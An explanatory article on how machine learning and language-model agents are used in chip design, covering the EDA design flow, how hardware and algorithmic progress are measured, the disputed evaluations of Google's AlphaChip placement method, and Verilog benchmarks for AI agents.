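# AI-assisted chip design and the contributions of hardware and algorithms to AI progress

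## How chips are designed and how AI progress is measured

AI-assisted chip design is the use of machine learning to do part of the work of designing integrated circuits. Until the 1970s, engineers drew circuits on graph paper and technicians cut the layers out of red film with knives (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). In the 1980s, software known as electronic design automation (EDA) took over much of that work. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, now dominate the EDA market. They began adding machine learning to their tools in the early 2020s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, and language models have since started to write design code and operate the tools.

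Some of the chips that AI helps design are AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Better chip design can therefore provide more computation for AI. How much this matters depends on how well AI systems design chips and on how much AI progress comes from better chips, rather than from more spending on chips or better algorithms.

### From specification to silicon

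An accelerator is a processor specialised for the massively parallel arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, describes several others in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Wong and colleagues divide the making of such a chip into thirteen stages, which overlap a good deal in practice.

Chip design starts with planning. Managers and senior engineers decide what the chip is for, how much it should improve on its predecessor, what it may cost and when it must ship. They record these decisions in a specification, mostly in prose and slides. Architects then turn the specification into a block diagram and decide how wide the matrix-multiplication engines are, how much memory sits on the chip, how much data the links between blocks carry, and how much area each block may occupy.

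Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in SystemVerilog. RTL specifies which data move between the chip's registers on each clock cycle and what logic or arithmetic happens on the way. Wong and colleagues estimate that only about 20–30% of the RTL in a modern system-on-chip is custom. The rest consists of blocks that the company reuses or licenses, such as memory controllers.

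In verification, engineers try to show that the RTL meets the specification. They build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs, often millions of random but legal ones, to a simulation of the design and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. For critical blocks they also use formal verification, in which a proof engine either proves that a property holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. Verification can take up to 70% of the total effort on a project. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) presents it as an activity that runs through the whole design flow, because a defect found late can send engineers back to a much earlier stage.

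Once the tests cover enough of the design, the team freezes the RTL, and a logic synthesis tool translates it into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a standard cell library, a catalogue of ready-made gate layouts for a particular manufacturing process. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the tool rewrites the logic in an intermediate form, shortens it, and then maps it onto cells. A separate program proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing.

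Physical design turns the netlist into a geometric layout. In floorplanning, engineers divide the chip's surface among its functional blocks and position the macros, which are large blocks that are mostly memories. Macro placement is the main part of floorplanning. Placement then assigns a location to each of millions of small cells. Clock-tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal to all parts of the chip at nearly the same instant, and routing draws the metal wires, on as many as 19 layers in a high-performance AI processor.

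The final checks are called sign-off. Software confirms that the layout follows the factory's geometric rules, which fill manuals of more than 1,000 pages for advanced processes. It also confirms that the wiring matches the netlist, that every signal arrives on time and that the supply voltage stays high enough across the chip. The company then sends the layout file to the factory, a step called tape-out after the magnetic tape that once carried the file.

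The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them to pattern wafers. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips in one passage and 3–4 months for fabrication in another. The first version rarely goes into production. Engineers test it, fix its faults and often order new masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars a set for an advanced process.

### Which stages have a score

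An optimiser needs a measurable objective, whether it is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, or a language model that revises its code after each failure. Physical design offers the most such measures, since tools can automatically compute total wire length, congestion (too many wires competing for the same space), timing and the number of rule violations. Synthesis yields estimates of area, delay and power. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which presents a language model for industrial code, packaged three freely available tools into a system that takes source files and testbenches and returns compilation status, simulation results, and area and timing estimates. It used those outputs as training signals.

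However, the scores tend to come late. A chip's speed depends on its wires, which are not in place until after routing. An optimiser working on an earlier stage must therefore use a proxy, such as estimated wire length during placement, and a layout that does well on the proxy may do less well after routing. This is one reason engineers repeat placement and routing many times. *VeriLoC* (2025) cites the problem as its motivation for predicting a design's quality directly from the RTL.

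Verification has scores too, but they are easy to misread. Code coverage is the share of lines, branches and signals that the tests have exercised. Functional coverage is the share of scenarios, from a list written by people, that the tests have reached. A design can have complete code coverage and still do the wrong thing if the engineers misunderstood what the customer wanted and built the same mistake into the reference model. RTL and a netlist can be proved exactly equivalent because both are formal objects, but there is no comparable proof that the RTL matches a specification written in English. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) identifies the central challenge of chip design as keeping the meaning the same across specification, code, tests and implementation.

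Architecture falls in between. Wong and colleagues consider its exploratory part well suited to AI, since a simulator can return a reward for each combination of cache sizes and bus widths. But somebody has to choose the workloads to simulate, and for an accelerator that takes years to develop, that means forecasting which AI models people will be running by then. Planning relies almost entirely on judgement, and the closest thing to a score for it is sales, which come years later.

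### Power, performance and area

Engineers judge a chip design by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Power is the electricity the chip draws, performance is how fast it runs, and area largely determines its cost, because a wafer yields fewer large chips than small ones.

Improving speed, power or area often worsens one of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slowest signal path in an accelerator runs through ten gates and that each takes 22 picoseconds, wiring included, for a total of 220. At 5 GHz the clock ticks every 200 picoseconds, so the signal would arrive too late and the chip would compute wrong results. The engineers could swap four of the gates for stronger versions that take 16 picoseconds each, which shortens the total to 196, but stronger gates leak more current and usually take up more room. They could instead raise the supply voltage, which speeds up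 every gate but increases power across the whole chip. Or they could leave the path unchanged and lower the clock speed by a tenth to 4.5 GHz, which gives the signal 222 picoseconds to arrive.

None of these options is best for power, performance and area at once, so a tool that optimises PPA needs weights that set how many watts or square millimetres a given gain in speed is worth. A phone maker will choose different weights from a data centre owner. For the same reason, a claim that an AI tool has cut a chip's area by 5% means little without knowing how the chip's power and timing changed.

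### Compute and the three meanings of "hardware"

Compute is the amount of computation that goes into training, running or experimenting on AI systems. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, while the compute of a training run is a total. Some definitions are broader: in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) the term covers software and infrastructure as well as chips. With the narrow definition, one can write:

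compute = spending × operations per dollar

Spending here means the cost of chip time, whether a company rents the chips or buys them and spreads the price over their working life. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI, uses as its benchmark an Nvidia H100 that costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Running continuously, the chip would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or about 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar of its purchase price. Cooling, networking, electricity and staff add to the cost in a real data centre.

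People use "hardware" to mean three different things in this formula. The first is better chips, which deliver more operations per dollar or per watt; this is hardware progress in the strict sense. The second is more chips, which requires more spending but no improvement in the chips. The third is the total compute used, which is the product of the first two and also grows when a company trains for longer on the chips it has. Growth in this total is compute scaling. AI can help design better chips without increasing the number of chips in the world, so a claim that "hardware drove AI progress" may or may not be about chip design.

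### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. One algorithm is twice as good as another, on the definition of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. This turns a vague notion into a factor that can go into the same formula as the chips:

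effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × compute

and therefore:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × spending × operations per dollar

*Transformative AI and Compute*, an earlier series of essays, multiplies the same three factors. Effective compute goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much compute it would have taken to "scale up" older methods until they matched newer systems. Scaling up allows more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Effective compute is thus the size of a hypothetical training run. Hernandez and Brown point out that if the old method could reach the new result only by something close to brute force, the number becomes astronomical and stops meaning much.

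A language model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues therefore use a slightly finer measure for these models, splitting effective compute into "effective parameters" and "effective data", both of which better algorithms can raise. An algorithm that doubles effective parameters and triples effective data multiplies effective compute by six. The measure covers only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, so it leaves out later improvements from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason in steps.

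### How to state a share of progress

In a hypothetical example, spending on chip time grows 100-fold while operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow 10-fold. Effective compute then grows 10,000-fold (100 × 10 × 10).

Dividing the 10,000 directly among the causes makes no sense, because each cause's share would depend on the order in which they came. If better chips come first, they raise effective compute from 1 to 10, a gain of 9 units. If the same chips come last, they raise it from 1,000 to 10,000, a gain of 9,000. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

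| Factor | Growth | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chip time | 100× | 2 | 50% |
| Operations per dollar | 10× | 1 | 25% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× | 1 | 25% |
| Effective compute | 10,000× | 4 | 100% |

Researchers often give doubling times instead, which must be converted to rates before they can be added. If spending doubles every 6 months, algorithmic efficiency every 12 and operations per dollar every 24 (these figures are also invented), the rates are 2, 1 and 0.5 doublings a year. Together, they double effective compute 3.5 times a year, or about every three and a half months. Better chips account for 0.5 of those 3.5 doublings, or 14%.

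The table also shows that a headline figure for hardware's contribution depends on what "hardware" means. In this invented history, hardware contributed 25% of the growth if the word means better chips, 50% if it means more chips and 75% if it means compute used.

### Why the factors are hard to keep apart

The arithmetic treats the three factors as separate, but they overlap somewhat. For example, chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits, and halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput, but this gain required both chips that support such numbers and training methods that tolerate them. Epoch AI credits both. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their measure of algorithmic progress leaves out this gain, along with gains from software that keeps chips busier. Another study could reasonably include them.

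Spending also has a technical component. A company can use ten times as many chips on one training run only if researchers know how to spread the work over them, and an accounting by cost counts that knowledge as spending. Operations per dollar, in turn, depends partly on pricing. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* notes that Nvidia's relatively high profit margins give its processors lower performance per dollar than some custom chips, so a price change can move the measure without any change in engineering. "Algorithmic efficiency" is a loose label too, since in practice it includes the effect of better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers "software progress" for this reason. It adds that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model whose own training compute usually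 goes uncounted.

A harder problem arises when the size of an algorithmic gain depends on how much compute one uses, a possibility that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines. For example, a new method might need half the compute of the old one in a small run and a tenth in a run a hundred times larger. If a laboratory adopts the method and also scales up a hundredfold, its effective compute grows 1,000 times. If one counts the switch first, the method contributed a factor of 2, which is 10% of the growth in logarithms. If one counts the scaling first, the method contributed a factor of 10, or 33%. Neither answer is wrong, so using logarithms no longer makes the method's share independent of the order of events.

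Even a clean accounting would not show how much progress each factor caused. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that more efficient training raises spending by making investment in AI more attractive. Better chips could plausibly have the same effect. So if better chips account for 25% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, that growth would not necessarily have been 25% smaller if chips had not improved. Laboratories might also have spent less, or they might have spent more to compensate.

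### Where chip design and AI progress meet

Better chips provide more compute for the same money, more compute trains better models, and better models may help to design better chips. Tom's Hardware describes this loop but notes that human engineers still define the architectures and decide what the chips are for. Whether the loop could accelerate on its own depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. In the invented table, if AI tools made one generation of chips 10% better in operations per dollar and the seller passed the whole gain on to buyers, that would add about 0.04 to the total of 4, or 1% of the growth. Similar gains over several generations would add up to more. *GATE* also accounts for how quickly gains spread. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip already in service, but a better chip design doesn't improve chips that companies have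 already bought.

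## Tests of reinforcement learning for chip layout

Outsiders have tested Google's method for macro placement more closely than any other AI chip-design technique. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that a reinforcement-learning agent could lay out blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as layouts that take engineers months. Google later named the method AlphaChip. Researchers at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) have since run Google's code on public designs, where it mostly did worse than an algorithm from the 1980s, a commercial tool and human designers. Google's researchers objected that the first of these tests left out essential parts of the method. The UCSD researchers restored most of those parts in a second test and got much the same result, but they could not include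 the proprietary TPU blocks for which Google built the method.

### How AlphaChip places a block

AlphaChip works on one block of a chip at a time, such as a memory controller or a compute unit. A chip has dozens of blocks, and each block in Google's main test contained up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. The method represents a block's netlist as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. A partitioning program first merges the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, because millions of nodes would be too many.

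The method divides the area available to the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. The agent places the macros one at a time, largest first, centring each on a grid cell. At every step, a neural network assigns a probability to each cell. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another one or push the local density of components above 60%, and the agent draws a location from the rest. Once all the macros are in place, a simple physical simulation positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together and adds a repulsive force where components overlap.

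The agent gets no reward until the layout is complete. It then receives:

reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The estimated wire length of each connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all its end points. For end points at (2, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 9), the rectangle is 5 wide and 8 high, so the estimate is 13. Congestion is the average over the most crowded tenth of the grid cells.

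This reward is a proxy that software can compute in milliseconds. Google needed a fast score because the agent needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and a commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single layout. The reward does not include timing or power, and Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on wire length to correlate with both. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that shortcuts such as the clustering and the grid did not significantly harm the feedback to the agent.

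Pre-training sets AlphaChip apart from older placement programs, which start afresh on every block. The researchers first trained a network to predict the reward for 10,000 finished layouts, so that it would learn a useful numerical description of a netlist. They built this network into the agent, then trained the agent on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. The pre-trained agent can lay out a new block in under a second, or it can train further on that block for a few hours, which Google calls fine-tuning. In Google's tests, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better proxy scores than 24 hours of training from scratch, and pre-training on 20 blocks gave better scores than pre-training on two or five.

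### The comparison with human designers

For the main test, Google fine-tuned the agent on five TPU blocks it had not seen before, for at most six hours each. The human layouts came from the production design of the previous TPU. A commercial tool placed the standard cells around the agent's macros and computed the final metrics. In the table, the worst violation is how late the slowest signal arrives, and the total violation is the combined lateness of all late signals. The percentages, calculated from the published figures, give the agent's result relative to the human one, and lower values are better throughout.

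| TPU block | Worst violation, human → agent (picoseconds) | Total violation, human → agent (nanoseconds) | Power | Wire length | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 → 84 | 47.6 → 23.3 | −4.0% | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| 2 | 75 → 59 | 98.1 → 170 | −12.1% | −6.1% | −16.3% |
| 3 | 18 → 11 | 0.2 → 2.2 | −2.8% | +0.3% | −0.2% |
| 4 | 58 → 52 | 17.9 → 0.7 | +1.8% | −2.3% | −0.5% |
| 5 | 107 → 68 | 97.2 → 141 | +1.5% | −3.7% | −0.6% |

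The article's phrase "superior or comparable" describes these numbers fairly. The agent had the smaller worst violation on all five blocks but the larger total violation on three. Its five layouts together drew 3.8% less power than the human ones, but only about 1% less if block 2 is excluded. The comparison may also be inexact because, according to the article, the TPU team supplied the figures for the human layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the evaluation software.

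Google also compared the agent with RePlAce, a free academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel one another. RePlAce finished in under an hour on one processor, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for three of the five blocks unusable because of timing or congestion.

### Simulated annealing and the first challenges

Simulated annealing is an older way to optimise the same kind of score. The program starts from any layout and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score. It also keeps some that worsen it, with a probability that falls during the run, which lets it escape from layouts that no single change can improve.

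Google's own comparison favoured the agent. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) ran 128 annealing experiments on each of five blocks and kept the best result for each. Annealing still used 14.4% more wire and had 24.1% more congestion than the agent on average. But this result depends on how good the annealing program is, and a second group at Google soon argued that the program was weak. Their draft, known as "Stronger Baselines", reported that annealing beat the agent when given more kinds of moves and a better starting layout. Google declined to publish the draft in 2022, after an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions.

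Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD ran the first outside test and presented it at the 2023 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD). Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten. The team ran the code that Google had released in 2022, wrote replacements for two functions that Google supplied only as binaries, and built its own annealing program from the description in the "Stronger Baselines" draft. On open-source processor designs, annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence both did better than Google's agent, as did human designers when they were not restricted to the grid.

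Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined the UCSD results with the unpublished Google draft and concluded that AlphaChip had not improved on existing methods. His article contains no new experiments, and Google's researchers point out that he co-authored the draft and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Several of his objections can still be checked against published data. He argues that Google ran RePlAce on clustered netlists, although RePlAce was not designed for them, and that the six-hour figure leaves out 48 hours of pre-training. He also doubts the timing results, because the reward ignores timing and five blocks are a small sample for such a noisy measurement.

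Timing results varied widely between training runs in later UCSD experiments. Nine runs on one small processor gave total violations between 60 and 355 nanoseconds, while power varied by less than 1%. The worst violation had a standard deviation of about 30 picoseconds, which is comparable to the agent's advantages of 6 to 52 picoseconds over the human designers in Google's table. However, the agent did better on that measure on all five blocks, which would happen by luck only once in 32 times if each block were a coin toss. It had lower total violations on two of the five blocks, which is not enough to show that either the agent or the human designers did better on that measure.

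### Google's reply and the second test

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the UCSD team had never run the method described in *Nature*. They said it had skipped pre-training, used far less compute, stopped training too early and chosen outdated test designs. UCSD responded with a larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. It covers three open-source designs, each in three manufacturing processes, and reports final metrics after complete routing, whereas Google's table reports metrics from an earlier stage.

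By then Google had released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent trained on 20 TPU blocks. UCSD fine-tuned this checkpoint on its test designs. It also improved its annealing program, which now runs as 80 parallel copies and periodically replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre process, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the measure used.

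| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total violation (nanoseconds) | Computation (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human designer | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | none given |

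Annealing reached the best proxy cost in six of the nine cases and Google's agent in the other three, including one without the checkpoint. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires in eight. Human designers generally beat the agent when it used the checkpoint on the two larger designs. Cheng and colleagues count six cases in which the agent with the checkpoint had a smaller total timing violation than annealing, although their table gives a slightly lower number.

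Google's most serious objection was that the UCSD team had not pre-trained the agent, since the method is designed to learn from earlier chips. On Ariane, a small open-source processor, Google's agent needed 48 hours of training from scratch to approach what the pre-trained one produced in six. The UCSD team had reason not to pre-train in 2023, because Google had not yet released a pre-trained model and had said in its instructions that training from scratch matched or beat the published results on Ariane. The objection mostly no longer applies to the second study, which tested a pre-trained checkpoint. The checkpoint usually gave better layouts than training from scratch, and it handled a 532-macro design on which training from scratch failed. But it saved little time on Ariane and still did worse than annealing on most designs.

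It is still unclear how much the method depends on similarity between the training and test blocks. The checkpoint was trained on TPU blocks, and UCSD tested it on other kinds of processor. If successive TPUs resemble one another, training on old blocks may help a great deal with new ones, which would be useful to Google but much less so to a company with a different product. Markov argues that this similarity, if it exists, would be a flaw in the evaluation, because test blocks that closely resemble the training blocks would make the method look better than it is. Settling the question would require running AlphaChip, annealing and commercial tools on TPU blocks absent from the training set, and publishing the metrics after routing with enough detail to judge how similar the blocks are.

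The second study largely resolves the complaint about compute. Google had used 16 GPUs and 512 collectors (processes that generate practice layouts), while the 2023 test used 8 GPUs and 26 collectors. UCSD increased the collectors to 256 and let the runs last longer. It kept the 8 GPUs, citing an earlier Google paper that recommends that setting. The best evidence that this was enough comes from the 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the only test block that Google has made public. The UCSD runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published run, while annealing reached 0.750. Google could remove the remaining doubt by running the UCSD designs on its own machines with its full settings.

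Goldie and colleagues also used UCSD's training curves to show that four of the 2023 runs had not converged. For the second study, the UCSD team doubled the length of training and repeated failed runs. Training from scratch still failed to converge on two designs. On a third, Ariane in a 12-nanometre process, one of two runs with identical settings succeeded and the other failed. Longer training therefore did not make the method converge reliably, though a team with more experience running it might have avoided some of the failures.

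The objection about old test designs is still partly valid. Chips at 45 or 12 nanometres differ physically from those below 7, where the manufacturing technique makes wiring congested at lower densities. The second study added a 7-nanometre process, but it is an academic model that no factory uses. Google's public version of Ariane comes from a real 7-nanometre process, but the file lacks the data needed to calculate timing and power, so outsiders can calculate only wire length and proxy cost. Goldie and colleagues know of no open design in a leading process, and outsiders cannot fully answer the objection without one.

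Google also considered it unfair to compare its agent with commercial software released years later. UCSD therefore ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 generations of Cadence's placer on one design and got similar layouts from all three. Google has contrary evidence from May 2020, when its engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. The agent beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Because the ranking was blind, this was a stronger test than the comparison in *Nature*. But licence terms forbid Google to publish comparisons with the vendors' tools, so nobody else can examine the layouts or check how well the engineers had set up the competing software.

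The evidence about the proxy is less open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of the agent's layouts for one design and measured how well the proxy cost predicted their final ranking. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing violation. Of two layouts picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has the lower power about 66% of the time and the smaller total violation about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Goldie and colleagues had complained that the 2023 version of this analysis left out layouts with a high proxy cost, which does tend to weaken a correlation. The second version has the same restriction. The restriction is defensible because an optimiser chooses among good layouts in its final hours, but a sample from several designs would be more convincing.

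The second study did not support one criticism of AlphaChip. The 2023 test had suggested that the agent benefited from initial component positions computed by a commercial tool, a step that the *Nature* paper had not described. Goldie and colleagues removed the step for a TPU block and saw almost no change. UCSD then tried several alternatives with the newer code, including no initial positions, and also found very similar results.

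### *Nature*'s review and the lawsuit

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the article warning that its performance claims were in question, and opened an investigation. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues see this as vindication and quote an editor's message that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum repeats earlier arguments and adds results for only one more proprietary block. On the day the addendum appeared, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the method's name and the release of the checkpoint. The checkpoint helped outside testing more than the addendum did, although Google did not release the training blocks.

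A former Google researcher who had questioned the work sued the company for wrongful dismissal under California's whistleblower law, alleging that the research was fraudulent. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. A ruling on his dismissal would not show which placement method is better.

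### AlphaChip in Google's own chips

Google's main argument for the method is that its engineers use it. Goldie and colleagues report 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the latest public TPU when they wrote. Another seven went into Axion, Google's data-centre CPU. They also say that the agent's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, but they give no power, timing or area figures for these chips.

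These counts show that the layouts were repeatedly good enough to manufacture on chips very important to Google, but not how a commercial placer or a good annealing program would have done on the same blocks. Markov suspects that Google used AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed, to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd and recall that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after the agent was ahead on the metrics. Google could test both accounts by publishing, for each block, the agent's layout metrics beside those of the best alternative the engineers had at the time.

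### Newer placement methods

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers outside Google had reproduced the claims in *Nature*. But many groups have built on the idea. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several successors, including ChiPFormer, which learns from stored layouts, and MaskRegulate, which adjusts an existing layout instead of building one from scratch. MaskRegulate's approach addresses the objection that AlphaChip's agent cannot move a macro once it has placed it, whereas annealing can move any macro at any time.

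*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies two other weaknesses in AlphaChip. The agent learns slowly because it gets no reward until it finishes a layout, and the reward formula omits things that engineers care about, such as power delivery and the spacing around macros. The paper proposes inferring a reward from layouts by human experts.

It is hard to tell how much these methods have improved on AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues complain that the reinforcement-learning papers since 2021 mostly report results on old contest circuits and omit power and timing after routing. A 2024 evaluation from China, which Markov cites, did compare final metrics for seven placement techniques on 20 circuits, seven of them with macros. The machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and other conventional optimisers.

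### What a better layout is worth to a whole chip

Placement affects power mainly through the wires, and using much less wire often reduces power only slightly. In the UCSD tests on BlackParrot in a 12-nanometre process, Cadence's layout had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 5% less power. Over all nine cases, Cadence's layouts used from about 2% more power than AlphaChip's to 8% less. So the choice between two serious placement methods changes a block's power by a few per cent.

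A saving on one block reduces the chip's total only in proportion to the block's share of it. The five blocks in *Nature* used 3.8% less power in total. If blocks with AI layouts drew half of a chip's power and each saved 3.8%, the chip would use 1.9% less. Speed is different because the slowest path limits the clock for everything that shares it. A faster layout for one block gains nothing if another block was the bottleneck, and engineers can often fix a moderate timing violation later in the flow, though the chip then uses somewhat more power. Area gains are also easy to overrate. As Markov notes, macro placement changes neither the size of the macros nor the outline of the chip, so a block that needs less room for its standard cells makes the chip cheaper only if engineers can then shrink the outline.

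The most favourable reading of the *Nature* results is that every block of an accelerator draws 3.8% less power at the same speed. A data centre limited by its electricity supply could then run about 4% more accelerators. The real figure would be lower, because memory chips, network links and cooling also use that supply, and a better macro layout does little or nothing to reduce the power drawn by memory chips and network links.

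## Benchmarks and prototypes of AI agents that design chips

AlphaChip handles one step of physical design. Language models can attempt many other steps of chip design, because RTL, test programs and the commands for EDA tools are all text. In 2023 researchers were testing these models on textbook exercises. By 2026 several teams had reported agents that turned a short description of a small processor or an accelerator block into a finished layout. But the best-known of these designs have run only in simulation or on reprogrammable chips, and the most striking claims about their speed and efficiency are based on estimates.

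### How an agent writes and corrects a circuit

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and read the results. To design hardware, the agent writes RTL and a testbench, runs a simulation, checks for mismatches between expected and actual outputs, and changes the code until the tests pass. It then runs synthesis and layout tools and keeps revising the code based on their timing reports.

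Suppose an engineer asks for a counter that goes from 0 to 9, returns to 0, and holds its value whenever an "enable" signal is low. An agent might write this Verilog, which is an invented example:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)             count <= 0;
  else if (count == 10)  count <= 0;
  else if (enable)       count <= count + 1;
```

The testbench keeps enable high and compares the counter with a reference after every clock tick. Both are at 9 after nine ticks, but after the tenth the reference is at 0 and the counter is at 10. The agent infers from this mismatch that the counter wraps one step too late and changes the 10 in the code to a 9, after which the test passes.

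The circuit is still wrong. If enable goes low while the count is 9, the counter returns to 0 instead of holding, because the code checks for 9 before it checks enable. A test that keeps enable high cannot expose this fault. A test that lowers enable only when the count is 3 also misses it, although that test exercises every branch of the code. The agent has to lower enable when the count is 9, which it will do only if it recognises the risky case or tries many random inputs.

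Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe in *Design Conductor* how an agent from their startup, Verkor, found the cause of a bug in a processor it was building for RISC-V, an open instruction set. The agent checked each value the processor stored against the output of Spike, a trusted RISC-V simulator, and found that the third value was wrong and in the wrong place. It then traced the error through a recording of the circuit's signals. The processor had jumped to a new address without cancelling the instruction it had already fetched from the old one, so the old instruction still ran.

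The division of labour between people and agents varies. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), engineers guided the agent, especially during debugging and synthesis. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work, while agents wrote and tested the RTL. The agents could also try their designs on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They mostly relied on feedback that took fewer resources. The log lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and 4 runs on the board.

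### Verilog benchmarks

The first widely used benchmark, *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), had only 156 problems, which ranged from simple logic to complex state machines and came from the teaching website HDLBits. Each answer was simulated and its outputs compared with those of a reference solution. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) added tasks that start from a written specification, and OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 63% of them.

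Nvidia then built a harder benchmark, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP, 2025). Human experts wrote its 783 problems, which fall into 13 categories of design and verification. No model solved more than 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt, and models did particularly poorly at writing testbenches. According to *ACE-RTL* (2026), CVDP separates strong models from weak ones better than earlier benchmarks, in part because its specifications and code are far longer. Some CVDP problems require an agent that can edit files and run tools.

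In December 2025, *David vs. Goliath* reported a best pass rate of 26.5% on a set of 336 CVDP problems. The 34% figure covers a different set of problems, so the lower rate does not indicate a decline. In March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* still described the scores of leading models as relatively low. Its researchers knew of no earlier study that had run CVDP in the agentic setting Nvidia intended. Both percentages date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

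Newer benchmarks use larger tasks. *BEHAVE* (2026) cites RealBench, which draws on real-world designs, and CktEvo, which covers changes to whole code repositories. In HSCO-Bench, which *CHIA* (2026) cites, agents design the hardware and software of a system-on-chip together. This task is much closer to an engineer's job than completing a single module.

### How benchmark scores can mislead

HDLBits is a public website, so a model may have seen its problems and other people's solutions during training. Such contamination could inflate the model's score, which would then partly reflect memory. Benchmark makers can reduce this risk by adding new problems regularly, and *BEHAVE* also cites NotSoTiny, a self-described "living" benchmark.

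Weak tests also inflate scores, as the counter example shows. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The VeriThoughts benchmark, described in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, therefore uses formal equivalence checking against a reference design. This is stricter, but a new design has no reference to check against.

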